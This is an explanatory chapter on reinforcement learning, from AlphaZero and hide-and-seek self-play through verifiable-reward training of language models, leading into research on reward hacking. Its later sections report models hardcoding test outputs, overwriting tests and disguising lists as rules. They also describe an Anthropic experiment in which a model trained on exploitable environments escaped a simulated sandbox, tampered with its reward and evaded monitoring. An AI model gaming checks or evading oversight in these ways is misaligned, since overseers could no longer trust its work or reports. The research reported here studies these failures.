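The 2017 AlphaZero paper covers the 12 most popular human chess openings, each recorded more than 100,000 times in an online database. AlphaZero discovered all 12 by itself and played each one frequently at some point in its training. In shogi, it often played one of the two most common human openings but rarely the other. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so the most likely reason it chose the same openings as people is that those openings are good.

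AlphaZero also departed from human habits. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) write in *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the full results, that the program seemed to put less weight than others on having more pieces than its opponent, and that it often gave up pieces for advantages that came much later.

AlphaGo Zero's training shows the order of learning more clearly. It started from random moves and played 4.9 million games in three days. After three hours it focused greedily on capturing stones, much as human beginners do. After 19 hours its games showed a basic grasp of which groups of stones can survive and how to control territory. By 70 hours it was fighting several connected battles at once, in a game that ended with a half-point win. In the corners, it preferred a weak move at 10 hours, a sequence common among professionals at 47 hours, and later a new variation of its own.

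AlphaGo Zero's designers were surprised that it understood *ladders* only much later in its training, since they are among the first things people learn about Go. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, threatening capture at every step, and a single stone in the far corner can decide whether the chase succeeds. Silver and colleagues don't explain the delay. One plausible reason is that a person can see the pattern and mentally extend it to the edge of the board, whereas a search has to work through dozens of moves to find out who wins. Tactics with quick results give the network something to learn from much sooner.

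After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within 24 hours of training. A second, larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used a similar method but also trained on human data.

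This strength came from both the trained network and the search during each match. The larger AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Its network alone, without any search, rated 3,055. That is close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, so the network had learned a great deal. But the gap of more than 2,000 points shows that AlphaGo Zero still depended heavily on searching ahead.

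### Hide-and-seek

Strategy can also build up without tree search. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used PPO and self-play to train simulated players in hide-and-seek. One team hid and the other searched, in a space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Players could lock objects in place so the other team couldn't move them. The hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move.

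The reward was simple, and unlike AlphaZero's, it came at every step after the preparation period rather than only at the end. Each hider received 1 when the whole team was out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Players were also penalized for straying too far from the play area. No reward depended on using a box or a ramp.

At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters by pushing boxes together or against doorways. The seekers needed another 75 million episodes to learn to move a ramp to a shelter and climb over its wall. About 10 million episodes later, the hiders had begun to move the ramps out of reach and lock them before the seekers could start.

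Baker and colleagues expected the progression to stop there, but after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because the simulator let players move themselves even when they were not standing on the ground. The hiders then learned to lock the boxes as well.

Other tricks also relied on flaws in the simulated physics. Some hiders got rid of ramps by forcing them through the outer walls, and some seekers launched themselves into the air by running a ramp into a wall at an angle. These players were still earning their rewards by hiding and seeking, as intended, but a robot that learned to box surf in simulation would have learned nothing useful. Competition makes it more likely that players will find such flaws, because a losing team gains from any method that works.

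The experiment supports the idea that opponents can create a curriculum for each other. Climbing over a wall became worth learning only once the hiders had built one, and no designer had set it as a task. The evidence that the players learned general skills is weaker. When Baker and colleagues gave them five new tasks involving memory and moving objects, earlier training on hide-and-seek helped on three.

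### Is reward enough?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and three colleagues proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. In one of their examples, a squirrel whose reward is to have enough food has to recognise nuts, move around, remember where it buried them and cope with rivals. A designer wouldn't need a separate goal for each ability, since a single reward in a rich environment would require all of them. AlphaZero was one of their main examples, because its openings, tactics and endgame play all came from the aim of winning.

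The proposal combines two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the policy with the highest reward would have these abilities. This is hard to dispute for any ability that helps to earn reward, but it doesn't explain how a program would find that policy. The second is that a program could find it in practice by trial and error. Silver and his co-authors conjectured that it could, but offered no guarantee about how much experience it would take. That is a large omission, because the video model that trained on FlowFree received a correct reward and still barely improved.

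AlphaZero supports the practical claim for board games, but it needed more than a reward. The 2017 paper lists what AlphaZero's designers supplied, including perfect knowledge of the rules for use in the search and a network structured to match the board's grid. These gave it no strategy, so its discovery of openings and sacrifices still supports the claim. But a learner outside a board game would have to learn an exact model of what each action leads to, or work without one.

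In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Vamplew and colleagues raised a different objection. They argued that many tasks involve several aims, and that a designer who combines them into a single number must fix the trade-off in advance. If people's priorities change, a program that has learned only the combined number may have to learn again, while one that tracks the aims separately can adjust. Defenders of a single reward can reply that one number can still represent any fixed trade-off. Results from chess can't settle the dispute, because winning is the game's only aim.

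There are also tasks that no reward of the standard kind can express, as Abel and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). Doina Precup and Satinder Singh co-wrote both that paper and *Reward is enough*. Suppose a robot chooses left or right twice, and the designer will accept only "left, left" or "right, right". The reward for the second choice can't depend on the first, because the state doesn't record it. Left would have to earn more reward than right on the second choice for "left, left" to beat "left, right", but less for "right, right" to beat "right, left", and no reward can do both.

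The designer could solve this by adding the first choice to the state, or by waiting until the end and giving a reward of 1 if the two choices match. The objection is therefore weaker when a judge sees the whole attempt before giving a win-or-lose reward. Such a judge can reward a wide range of goals, but this makes credit assignment (working out which actions led to the result) harder.

Even if reward is enough to produce a skill, the skill may be narrow. According to the 2018 AlphaZero announcement, systems that master a specific task often fail when the task changes even slightly. AlphaZero needed separate training for each game, and people later found ways to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program trained by similar methods.

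### What games provide

This kind of training is practical for backgammon, chess and Go partly because their rules are exact, so a computer can work out what each move leads to. Tesauro gave this as one reason why researchers have long favoured board games for testing. A program called MuZero can search without being given the rules. It learns its own model of how moves change the position and, as Wu and colleagues report, matches AlphaZero's strength in chess, shogi and Go. But it learns that model from games played under the real rules, so it still needs a dependable source of experience.

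Simulation is also fast. AlphaZero spent about 40 milliseconds on each training move in chess, so a 100-move game took about four seconds, and thousands of processors could play at once. If each attempt took a day, 44 million attempts would take about 120,000 years, or 120 years with a thousand running in parallel.

The score is also exact, so a player can't win by making a lost position look good. Exact scoring and fast simulation are also possible outside games. Wu and colleagues mention that researchers have extended AlphaZero's approach to find new methods for multiplying matrices and sorting lists. A computer can quickly test whether a proposed method for either task works and how efficient it is.

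Finally, failure in self-play is harmless. Every decisive game includes a loss, and AlphaZero's early games were full of obvious blunders. Those losses used only electricity and computing time, and the program needed them to learn which positions to avoid.

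## Training language models on right-or-wrong answers

A computer can quickly check results in mathematics and programming, as it can in board games. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) uses such checks to train language models.

Suppose the question is "What is 17 × 24?" A pretrained model writes eight solutions, each with working and a final answer in a box. The *verifier*, here a short program, compares each boxed answer with 408 and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If two answers are correct, GRPO makes every token in those two solutions more likely and every token in the other six less likely, whatever the quality of the working. Training then moves on to other questions.

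*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) lists three kinds of check that a program can perform: comparing an answer with a known one, running code against tests, and confirming that a text follows a rule, such as a required format. If there is no known answer, a second language model can act as the judge.

This differs from AlphaZero's training in several ways. AlphaZero started from random moves, whereas a pretrained model can already solve some of the problems. The model usually has no opponent that improves along with it. The verifier can also make mistakes. For example, a simple answer checker may reject "0.5" because its key lists "1/2". Some programs learn to pass the check without doing the task.

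### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

RLVR became widely known in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The paper describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped the usual supervised training on worked solutions because it suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model would discover.

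The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. A program checked accuracy by comparing answers or running code. The format reward required the model to put its reasoning between a pair of tags. DeepSeek chose not to use a neural network to score the reasoning, because it had found that models learn to exploit such scores in large training runs.

Training lasted 10,400 updates of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts, roughly an eighth of the number of chess games AlphaZero played. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. Both of these higher figures are well above the average for human competitors.

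The model's answers also became much longer, although no reward depended on length. It increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, presumably because attempts that did so succeeded more often. When the designers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 updates, both length and accuracy jumped.

DeepSeek also noticed a sudden increase in the word "wait" when the model reconsidered a step, and called this an "aha moment". The word itself does little unless the model has something to reconsider. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a 4-billion-parameter model before and after RLVR. Training increased its use of "Wait" from 0.3 to about 5.7 times per answer. But when they forced the untrained model to write "Wait" at predetermined kinds of places, its accuracy on AIME problems fell from 10.0% to 4.5%.

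DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Neither part of the reward discouraged this. The model was also limited at tasks outside its training, such as writing. To fix these problems, DeepSeek trained a second model, DeepSeek-R1, in several stages. It started with supervised training on thousands of readable examples, then added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This reward slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it because it made the reasoning more readable. Later stages added more supervised training and rewards based on human preferences. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

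By late 2026 RLVR had become routine. Zhang and colleagues call it standard for improving mathematical reasoning, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers often use it in fine-tuning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this kind of training as central to reasoning systems such as OpenAI's o1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5. Its main practical advantage is that nobody has to rate each answer, but this applies only to tasks where there is a usable way to check answers. DeepSeek-R1, for example, needed other kinds of reward for general questions.

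### Why the success rate rises

Mroueh proved that, under certain assumptions, GRPO raises a model's chance of success on a question above its starting value. The proof includes a penalty, of strength β, that many designers add to stop the model from drifting too far from where it started.

If the model currently succeeds with probability p and its results have standard deviation s, GRPO's advantages are (1 − p)/s for a success and −p/s for a failure. The policy that best balances these advantages against the penalty takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(advantage/β), and rescales the results to add up to 1. Correct answers therefore gain on wrong ones by a factor of

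e^((1 − p)/(βs)) ÷ e^(−p/(βs)) = e^(1/(βs))

Mroueh's recursion follows from this. If p₀ is the starting success rate and pₙ is the rate after round n, then

pₙ/(1 − pₙ) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × e^(1/(βsₙ₋₁))

where sₙ₋₁ = √(pₙ₋₁(1 − pₙ₋₁) + ε), and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The left side is the odds of success. The exponential is always greater than 1, so the odds in every round are higher than the starting odds.

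| Round | Success rate with β = 5 | Success rate with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 75.3% |
| 2 | 28.0% | 71.7% |
| 3 | 28.1% | 69.7% |
| Eventually | 28.1% | 68.1% |

A weaker penalty allows a larger gain, but the rate doesn't always settle. With β = 5 and a starting rate of 0.1%, it keeps jumping up and down, though always above 0.1%.

The proof assumes that the model can represent any policy and finds the best one in each round. It leaves out clipping, the limit that GRPO normally places on each update. It also assumes that the penalty always compares the model with the original, but DeepSeek replaced its reference model every 400 updates, which lets the model drift further. The starting success rate must be above zero, because multiplying zero odds by any factor still gives zero.

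Mroueh tested the theory by training a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Average success on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. Questions that the model never solved at the start hardly improved, as the theory predicts. But with the β of 0.1 used here, the formula multiplies the odds of success by at least e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the model should almost always solve any question it initially solved even 0.1% of the time. The 37.5% average means that training fell short of the formula, that the model started with virtually no chance on many questions, or both.

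The formula also treats each question separately, and it can only make a correct answer more likely if the starting model could already write it. A real model uses the same weights for every question, so training on one problem can help or harm its performance on another. The proof therefore can't show whether RLVR teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

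Researchers usually study this question with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and its overall score is the average across problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A high k shows which problems the model can solve at least occasionally.

Suppose that before training, a model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves 40 of them 90% of the time and never solves the other 60.

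| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 36% |
| 10 | 40% | 40% |
| 100 | 99% | 40% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a less extreme crossing of this kind in maths, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On the maths collection Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR mainly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce. By contrast, training a model on solutions written by a stronger model raised its scores at every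 k.

Another experiment supports the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the model solved all 29 without RLVR.

A model can also score well at high k by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so picking numbers at random would give a pass@256 of 23%. To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the working for some of the hardest problems. Of 25 GSM8K problems that the starting model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one solution with sound working. They also saw the crossing in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

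Even if Yue and colleagues are right, the improvement is valuable, because someone who can't check answers has no way to pick the one correct solution out of 256.

### Does longer training help?

Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve. Results in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) suggest that the choice of problems matters as well as the length of training. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 maths problems, going through the set 20 times. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder test collections rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

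They attribute the fall to continued practice on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem one time in eight, the chance of failing 256 times in a row is about one in 700 trillion, so more practice on it can't noticeably raise pass@256. The extra practice can still make the model's solutions less varied, which hurts on problems where only an unusual approach works.

Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the starting model had failed 256 times became solvable during training. A larger number went from solvable to unsolvable, which hid the gains in the average. Some of the gains may be luck, since a problem with a true success rate of 0.2% has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts.

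A second experiment avoids this difficulty by measuring the overall score. Chen and colleagues trained only on problems that the current model had failed in all eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the starting model's on the harder collections. GRPO would get no training signal from these problems, because it subtracts the group's average score and all eight scores are equal. Chen and colleagues instead left each failure's score at −1, so training made those wrong answers less likely and all others slightly more likely. A method they based on this idea solved 19 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME within 256 attempts, against 16 for the starting model and 14 for ordinary GRPO. With a single attempt it was slightly less accurate than GRPO, at 9.9% against 10.8%.

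Zhang and colleagues found another reason not to judge training by pass@256 alone. They built a hybrid from the versions of their 4-billion-parameter model before and after RLVR. At each position, the hybrid compares the two versions' most likely tokens. If they differ, it uses the trained version's token, and otherwise it samples from the untrained version. Only about 4% of tokens came from the trained version, yet the hybrid kept about 90% of the gain in accuracy.

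| Attempts at each of 120 AIME problems | Before training | After training | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The trained model's lead disappears at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But the hybrid beats the trained model by 6.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0), so some of what the model learned is useful on problems it rarely solves by itself. It may rarely solve them because its answers have become too alike. Among 16 answers to a problem, the untrained model produced 15.6 different openings on average and the trained model 3.2. The hybrid's lead over the untrained model is less certain, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that training created new lines of reasoning.

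### Combining skills

Part of the dispute comes from treating "more reliable" and "new" as opposites. With the 20-choice lock, raising the reliability of each choice from 50% to 90% made the whole task feasible, when before it was practically impossible even with 256 attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that RLVR can build new chains of reasoning by making the model more reliable at sub-tasks it can already solve.

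Practising the steps separately may not be enough, though. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to update data structures, such as by inserting a number into a list. Some models practised single operations and others practised sequences, and both received a right-or-wrong reward for the final result. Practice on sequences also improved performance on single operations, or at least preserved it. Practice on single operations helped much less with sequences. On the hardest task, where the model had to merge results from separate branches, accuracy soon fell to near zero as problems grew. A model that has practised only single operations hasn't practised carrying a result forward or switching between operations, and an early mistake can make all the later steps wrong.

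This helps explain why earlier results seemed to conflict. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate maths skills and found little improvement on problems that combined them, typically 6 percentage points at most. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which solving the second required the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model then reached 69.4% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after training on ordinary problems. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 78.4%, compared with 58.5%.

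Models can still handle some new combinations of skills better than others. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models learned to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target value. They succeeded with more numbers than in training and with new arrangements of the calculation, but remained weak on some deeply nested arrangements.

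These experiments show that training on results can teach a model to handle longer or differently arranged tasks than it practised. They are weaker evidence against Yue and colleagues' conclusion, because most of them measure average accuracy and don't test whether the starting model would have succeeded at least once in hundreds of attempts.

### Random and wrong rewards

Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that some models improve at maths even when the rewards are random or wrong. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on six collections of problems, before and after training with incorrect rewards. Qwen3-8B improved substantially, but Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B still had low accuracy. A reward that doesn't depend on being right can't teach a model which answers are right, so the improvement must have come from something Qwen already had.

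Formatting is one possible explanation. If the verifier checks only boxed answers, even a reward for matching a wrong answer favours solutions with a box. Chen and colleagues found that a more lenient rule for finding the boxed answer raised the untrained model's scores on every collection, so some of its apparent errors were formatting errors. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* attributes most of the gain from short training to formatting and reports a modest improvement in reasoning after longer training. Zhang and colleagues recovered 35% of the gain from RLVR by making the untrained model begin every answer with "Alright", as the trained model did.

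*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that training with random rewards and clipping mainly changes how varied a model's answers are. In theory, the updates from random rewards cancel out on average, but clipping can disturb this balance. Less variety could raise a score without teaching the model any maths. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% over many wrong ones. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its accuracy on that question rises to 100%. On a question where the most common answer is wrong, the same change lowers accuracy to zero.

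A third explanation is that the model has memorised test answers from its pretraining data, and almost any reinforcement learning makes it more likely to recall them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* tested for memorised questions by showing models the beginning of a question and measuring how well they completed it. It found signs of memorisation in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, weaker signs in Qwen3-8B, and no sign that the training had activated memorised answers in the Llama and OLMo models.

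*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a more direct test on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards produced lasting gains on these problems, while random and incorrect rewards did not. So correct rewards can teach a model something, but a higher score on a familiar test doesn't show that they did. To check, a researcher should also train a copy of the model with random rewards and compare the two on new problems, using a checker that accepts correct answers in any reasonable format.

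## When the check can be passed without doing the task

A verifier that accepts wrong answers can do more harm than one that rejects correct answers, because rewarding wrong answers during training makes them more common. Suppose a language model has to write a program that sorts lists, and the verifier tests the program on three lists. A program that can sort any list gets a reward of 1, but so does a program that stores the three expected outputs and prints the one that matches, even though it can't sort any other list.

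Earning the reward without doing the intended task is called *reward hacking*. The program with the stored outputs exploits something the reward leaves out, as did the boat that circled a lagoon for points. A model can also interfere with the check itself, which researchers call *reward tampering*. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) mentions models that have overwritten the tests for their code or made a program stop early to get a passing score. In a related problem, *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward is correct in training but the program learns the wrong goal.

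### When one reward can replace another

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares the true reward, which measures what the designer wants, with a *proxy*, the reward that training actually uses. Let J_true(π) and J_proxy(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under each. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

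J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

A change of policy can raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, though training may never make that change. Skalse and colleagues' definition doesn't depend on whether it does, because nobody can reliably predict which policies training will reach.

The paper's main example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the two rewards are hackable. Cleaning the attic alone earns 1 from the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, but the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no cleaning plan scores higher on the proxy than one the owner would prefer.

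That changes if the robot can also act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, on 60% of days. On average, it earns 0.6 from the proxy and is worth 0.6 to the owner. Another robot cleans only the kitchen, every day. It earns nothing from the proxy but is worth 1, so the proxy ranks the two robots the wrong way round. Skalse and colleagues proved that if every random policy is available, two rewards are always hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects their second theorem and shows that, outside some special cases, a finite list of policies allows a useful proxy that isn't hackable.

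Language models choose their words partly at random, so by this standard almost any imperfect verifier is hackable. But imperfect verifiers don't always cause trouble. Skalse and colleagues cite 2022 experiments in which Pan and colleagues trained programs on deliberately flawed proxies and found reward hacking in five of nine settings.

In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition. It starts with a reference policy, such as the model before training, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward on that policy's behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition, calling the proxy hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. This is closer to a designer's usual worry that training will make the model worse.

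### Two per cent against five per cent

Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem in 2% of its attempts, passes the verifier with an exploit in 5%, and fails in the rest. The verifier gives solutions and exploits the same reward of 1, so in 1,000 attempts, training would reinforce the exploit 50 times and the solution 20 times. About 71% of the rewarded attempts would be exploits.

A simple example is a policy with one adjustable number for each of the three kinds of attempt, where the probability of each kind is proportional to e raised to its number. If training follows the exact REINFORCE gradient, the exploit's number at first rises 2.5 times as fast as the solution's. As the exploit becomes more common, its number rises even faster.

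| Point in training | Exploit | Honest solution | Accepted by the verifier | Exploits among accepted attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.0% | 2.0% | 7.0% | 71% |
| 1 | 23.6% | 5.5% | 29.1% | 81% |
| 2 | 51.1% | 7.3% | 58.4% | 88% |
| 3 | 84.6% | 5.3% | 89.9% | 94% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 1.6% | 99.3% | 98% |

Honest solutions become more common at first, because both they and exploits replace failed attempts. As failures run out, exploits start to replace honest solutions. Between points 2 and 4, the proxy rises while the true success rate falls, as in Skalse and colleagues' definition. By point 4, the model is worse at the task than before training. A designer who watched only the reward would see it rise steadily from 7% to 99%.

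If the model had started with honest solutions at 5% and the exploit at 2%, the two columns would swap, and the exploit would peak at 7.3% and then fade away. In this calculation, whichever kind of answer is more common at the start eventually replaces the other. The result is milder under Mroueh's formula for GRPO, in which training multiplies the probability of every accepted answer to a question by the same factor. With the original starting rates of 5% for the exploit and 2% for honest solutions, accepted answers would remain 71% exploits and 29% honest solutions, so honest success could rise to 29%.

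Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out a more general condition for exploits to take over. Let q be the share of accepted attempts that are exploits. Let H, G and N be the average REINFORCE push from an exploit, a correct answer and a rejected attempt. Each is a list with one entry for every adjustable number in the policy. If training follows the exact gradient, q grows whenever

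(H − G)·(G − N) + q‖H − G‖² > 0

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so exploits reinforce themselves more strongly as they become more common. The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour exploits over correct answers.

In the three-number policy, the first term is −1 and the second is 2q, so exploits take over whenever they make up more than half of accepted attempts. With other policies, exploits can spread from a smaller share. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, exploits started at 30% of accepted attempts and their share grew. Correctness improved at first, then declined.

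### Experiments with weak checks

Helff and colleagues studied logic puzzles about trains. A model gets a list of trains, with facts such as the colours of their cars, and is told which go east and which go west. It has to write a short rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A weak verifier checks only whether the answer labels these trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing each train's direction ("train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east") instead of finding a rule.

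To detect such shortcuts, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars in a copy of each puzzle and tested the same answer on both versions. A rule about red cars still works on the copy, but a list of train names fails. Across all the models, they found 40 shortcuts in the ten easiest puzzle levels and 458 in the ten hardest. GPT-5-mini produced none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some answers were lists disguised as rules, such as "a train goes east if it has this particular car, or that one", and so on.

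Models trained without RLVR, such as GPT-4.5, took no shortcuts, but this is weak evidence against RLVR because those models differ from GPT-5 in many other ways. Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of the same model, changing only the verifier. With the weak verifier, a gap between scores on the original and renamed puzzles opened midway through training and kept growing. With a verifier that used renamed puzzles, the gap stayed close to zero. This is good evidence that the weak verifier caused the shortcuts, though only for one family of puzzles.

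Moya and colleagues produced a more extreme result with a language model of half a billion parameters. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer. Every prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct, so copying the hint always earned the reward. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% exploits and 40% answers that the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new questions, but only 2.2% were correct.

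In the three-number policy, an exploit and a solution that start out equally likely would stay equally likely. The model probably came to favour the exploit here because copying a hint is easier to learn than applying the rules. Moya and colleagues had also shown the model how to cheat, so the experiment can't show how often exploits arise by themselves. It does show that a rising reward can completely hide a collapse in correctness.

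In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested finished models without training them. They gave each model a text-based game and access to files that included planted exploits, such as a hidden copy of the answer or a bug in the game's code. They then made three of the games harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi. For most models and games, the model used an exploit more often as the game got harder.

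A similar pattern in training would be a serious problem, because the model might learn to cheat on the hard tasks it most needs to learn to solve. Suppose a model finds an exploit in 5% of attempts, however hard the task is. If it solves an easy task honestly in 20% of attempts, exploits make up 20% of its rewarded attempts. If it solves a hard task honestly in only 2% of attempts, exploits make up 71%.

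Across 21 games, 12 models used an exploit in an average of 17.2% of trials, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Each trial consisted of three games in a row, and an exploit in any one of them counted. These rates may overstate cheating, because opening the hidden answer file counted as an exploit even if the model didn't use the answer. In a separate test with ten games of Wordle in a row, models that had used an exploit once nearly always did so again.

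Evidence about whether more capable models cheat more often is mixed. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) compares several tests. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI. Cursor, which makes a code editor, found that more capable models generally cheated more, except among GPT models. On ImpossibleBench, more capable models also generally cheated more, except among Claude models, while on SpecBench they generally cheated less. Rogero argues that the methods of cheating are nonetheless becoming more sophisticated.

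### Reward hacking in commercial training

AI companies train their models in large collections of *environments*, each consisting of a task, the software the model can use and a check that produces the reward. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how faulty environments affected the company's training.

In February 2026, while training a model called Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was addressing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had apparently picked up the habit in environments whose instructions mentioned one. The model was also adding large numbers of disclaimers and caveats to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty.

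By spring, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. In that time it flagged over 10% of the environments in use and put them back only after fixing them. The faults ranged from reward hacking to broken tasks and incorrect settings, so a model could presumably exploit only some of the flagged environments. Automated monitors had already flagged some faulty environments, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so training on them continued for longer.

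### How cheating spreads to other behaviour

Learning to cheat on coding tests can also lead a model to behave badly in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about possible exploits and then trained it in real coding environments where those exploits worked. Rogero reports that learning to cheat greatly increased other unwanted behaviour, including deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

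Anthropic followed this in August 2026 with a larger experiment. It trained an Opus-class model in 80 of its own environments that it knew were exploitable, either because a model had already cheated in them during a real training run or because reviewers had found weaknesses. Anthropic considers this a plausible approximation of what its normal training would have been like without its efforts to prevent cheating.

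The researchers then tested the model in simulations in which another language model generated the results of its actions. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and attacked simulated systems belonging to other organisations. It had never made such attacks before it was trained in exploitable environments. It also tampered with its own reward, gave dangerous advice to satisfy a grader and tried to evade monitoring so that it could cheat.

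The model appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or no harmful action that would earn a high reward, so an ordinary safety test could easily miss the problem. The researchers found no sign of self-preservation, of sabotaging research or of seeking rewards beyond the current task. This behaviour is narrower than what MacDiarmid and colleagues observed, which included sabotage.

One possible explanation is that the 80 environments had different weaknesses, so no single trick would work in all of them, but a general habit of working out what the grader rewards would. OpenAI calls this habit *reward-seeking*, and found that partly trained versions of several advanced models explicitly reasoned about what their grader would reward. In a related test described by Rogero, OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research gave the model o3 conflicting information about what people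 wanted and what the grader would reward. As training went on, o3 increasingly favoured what the grader would reward.

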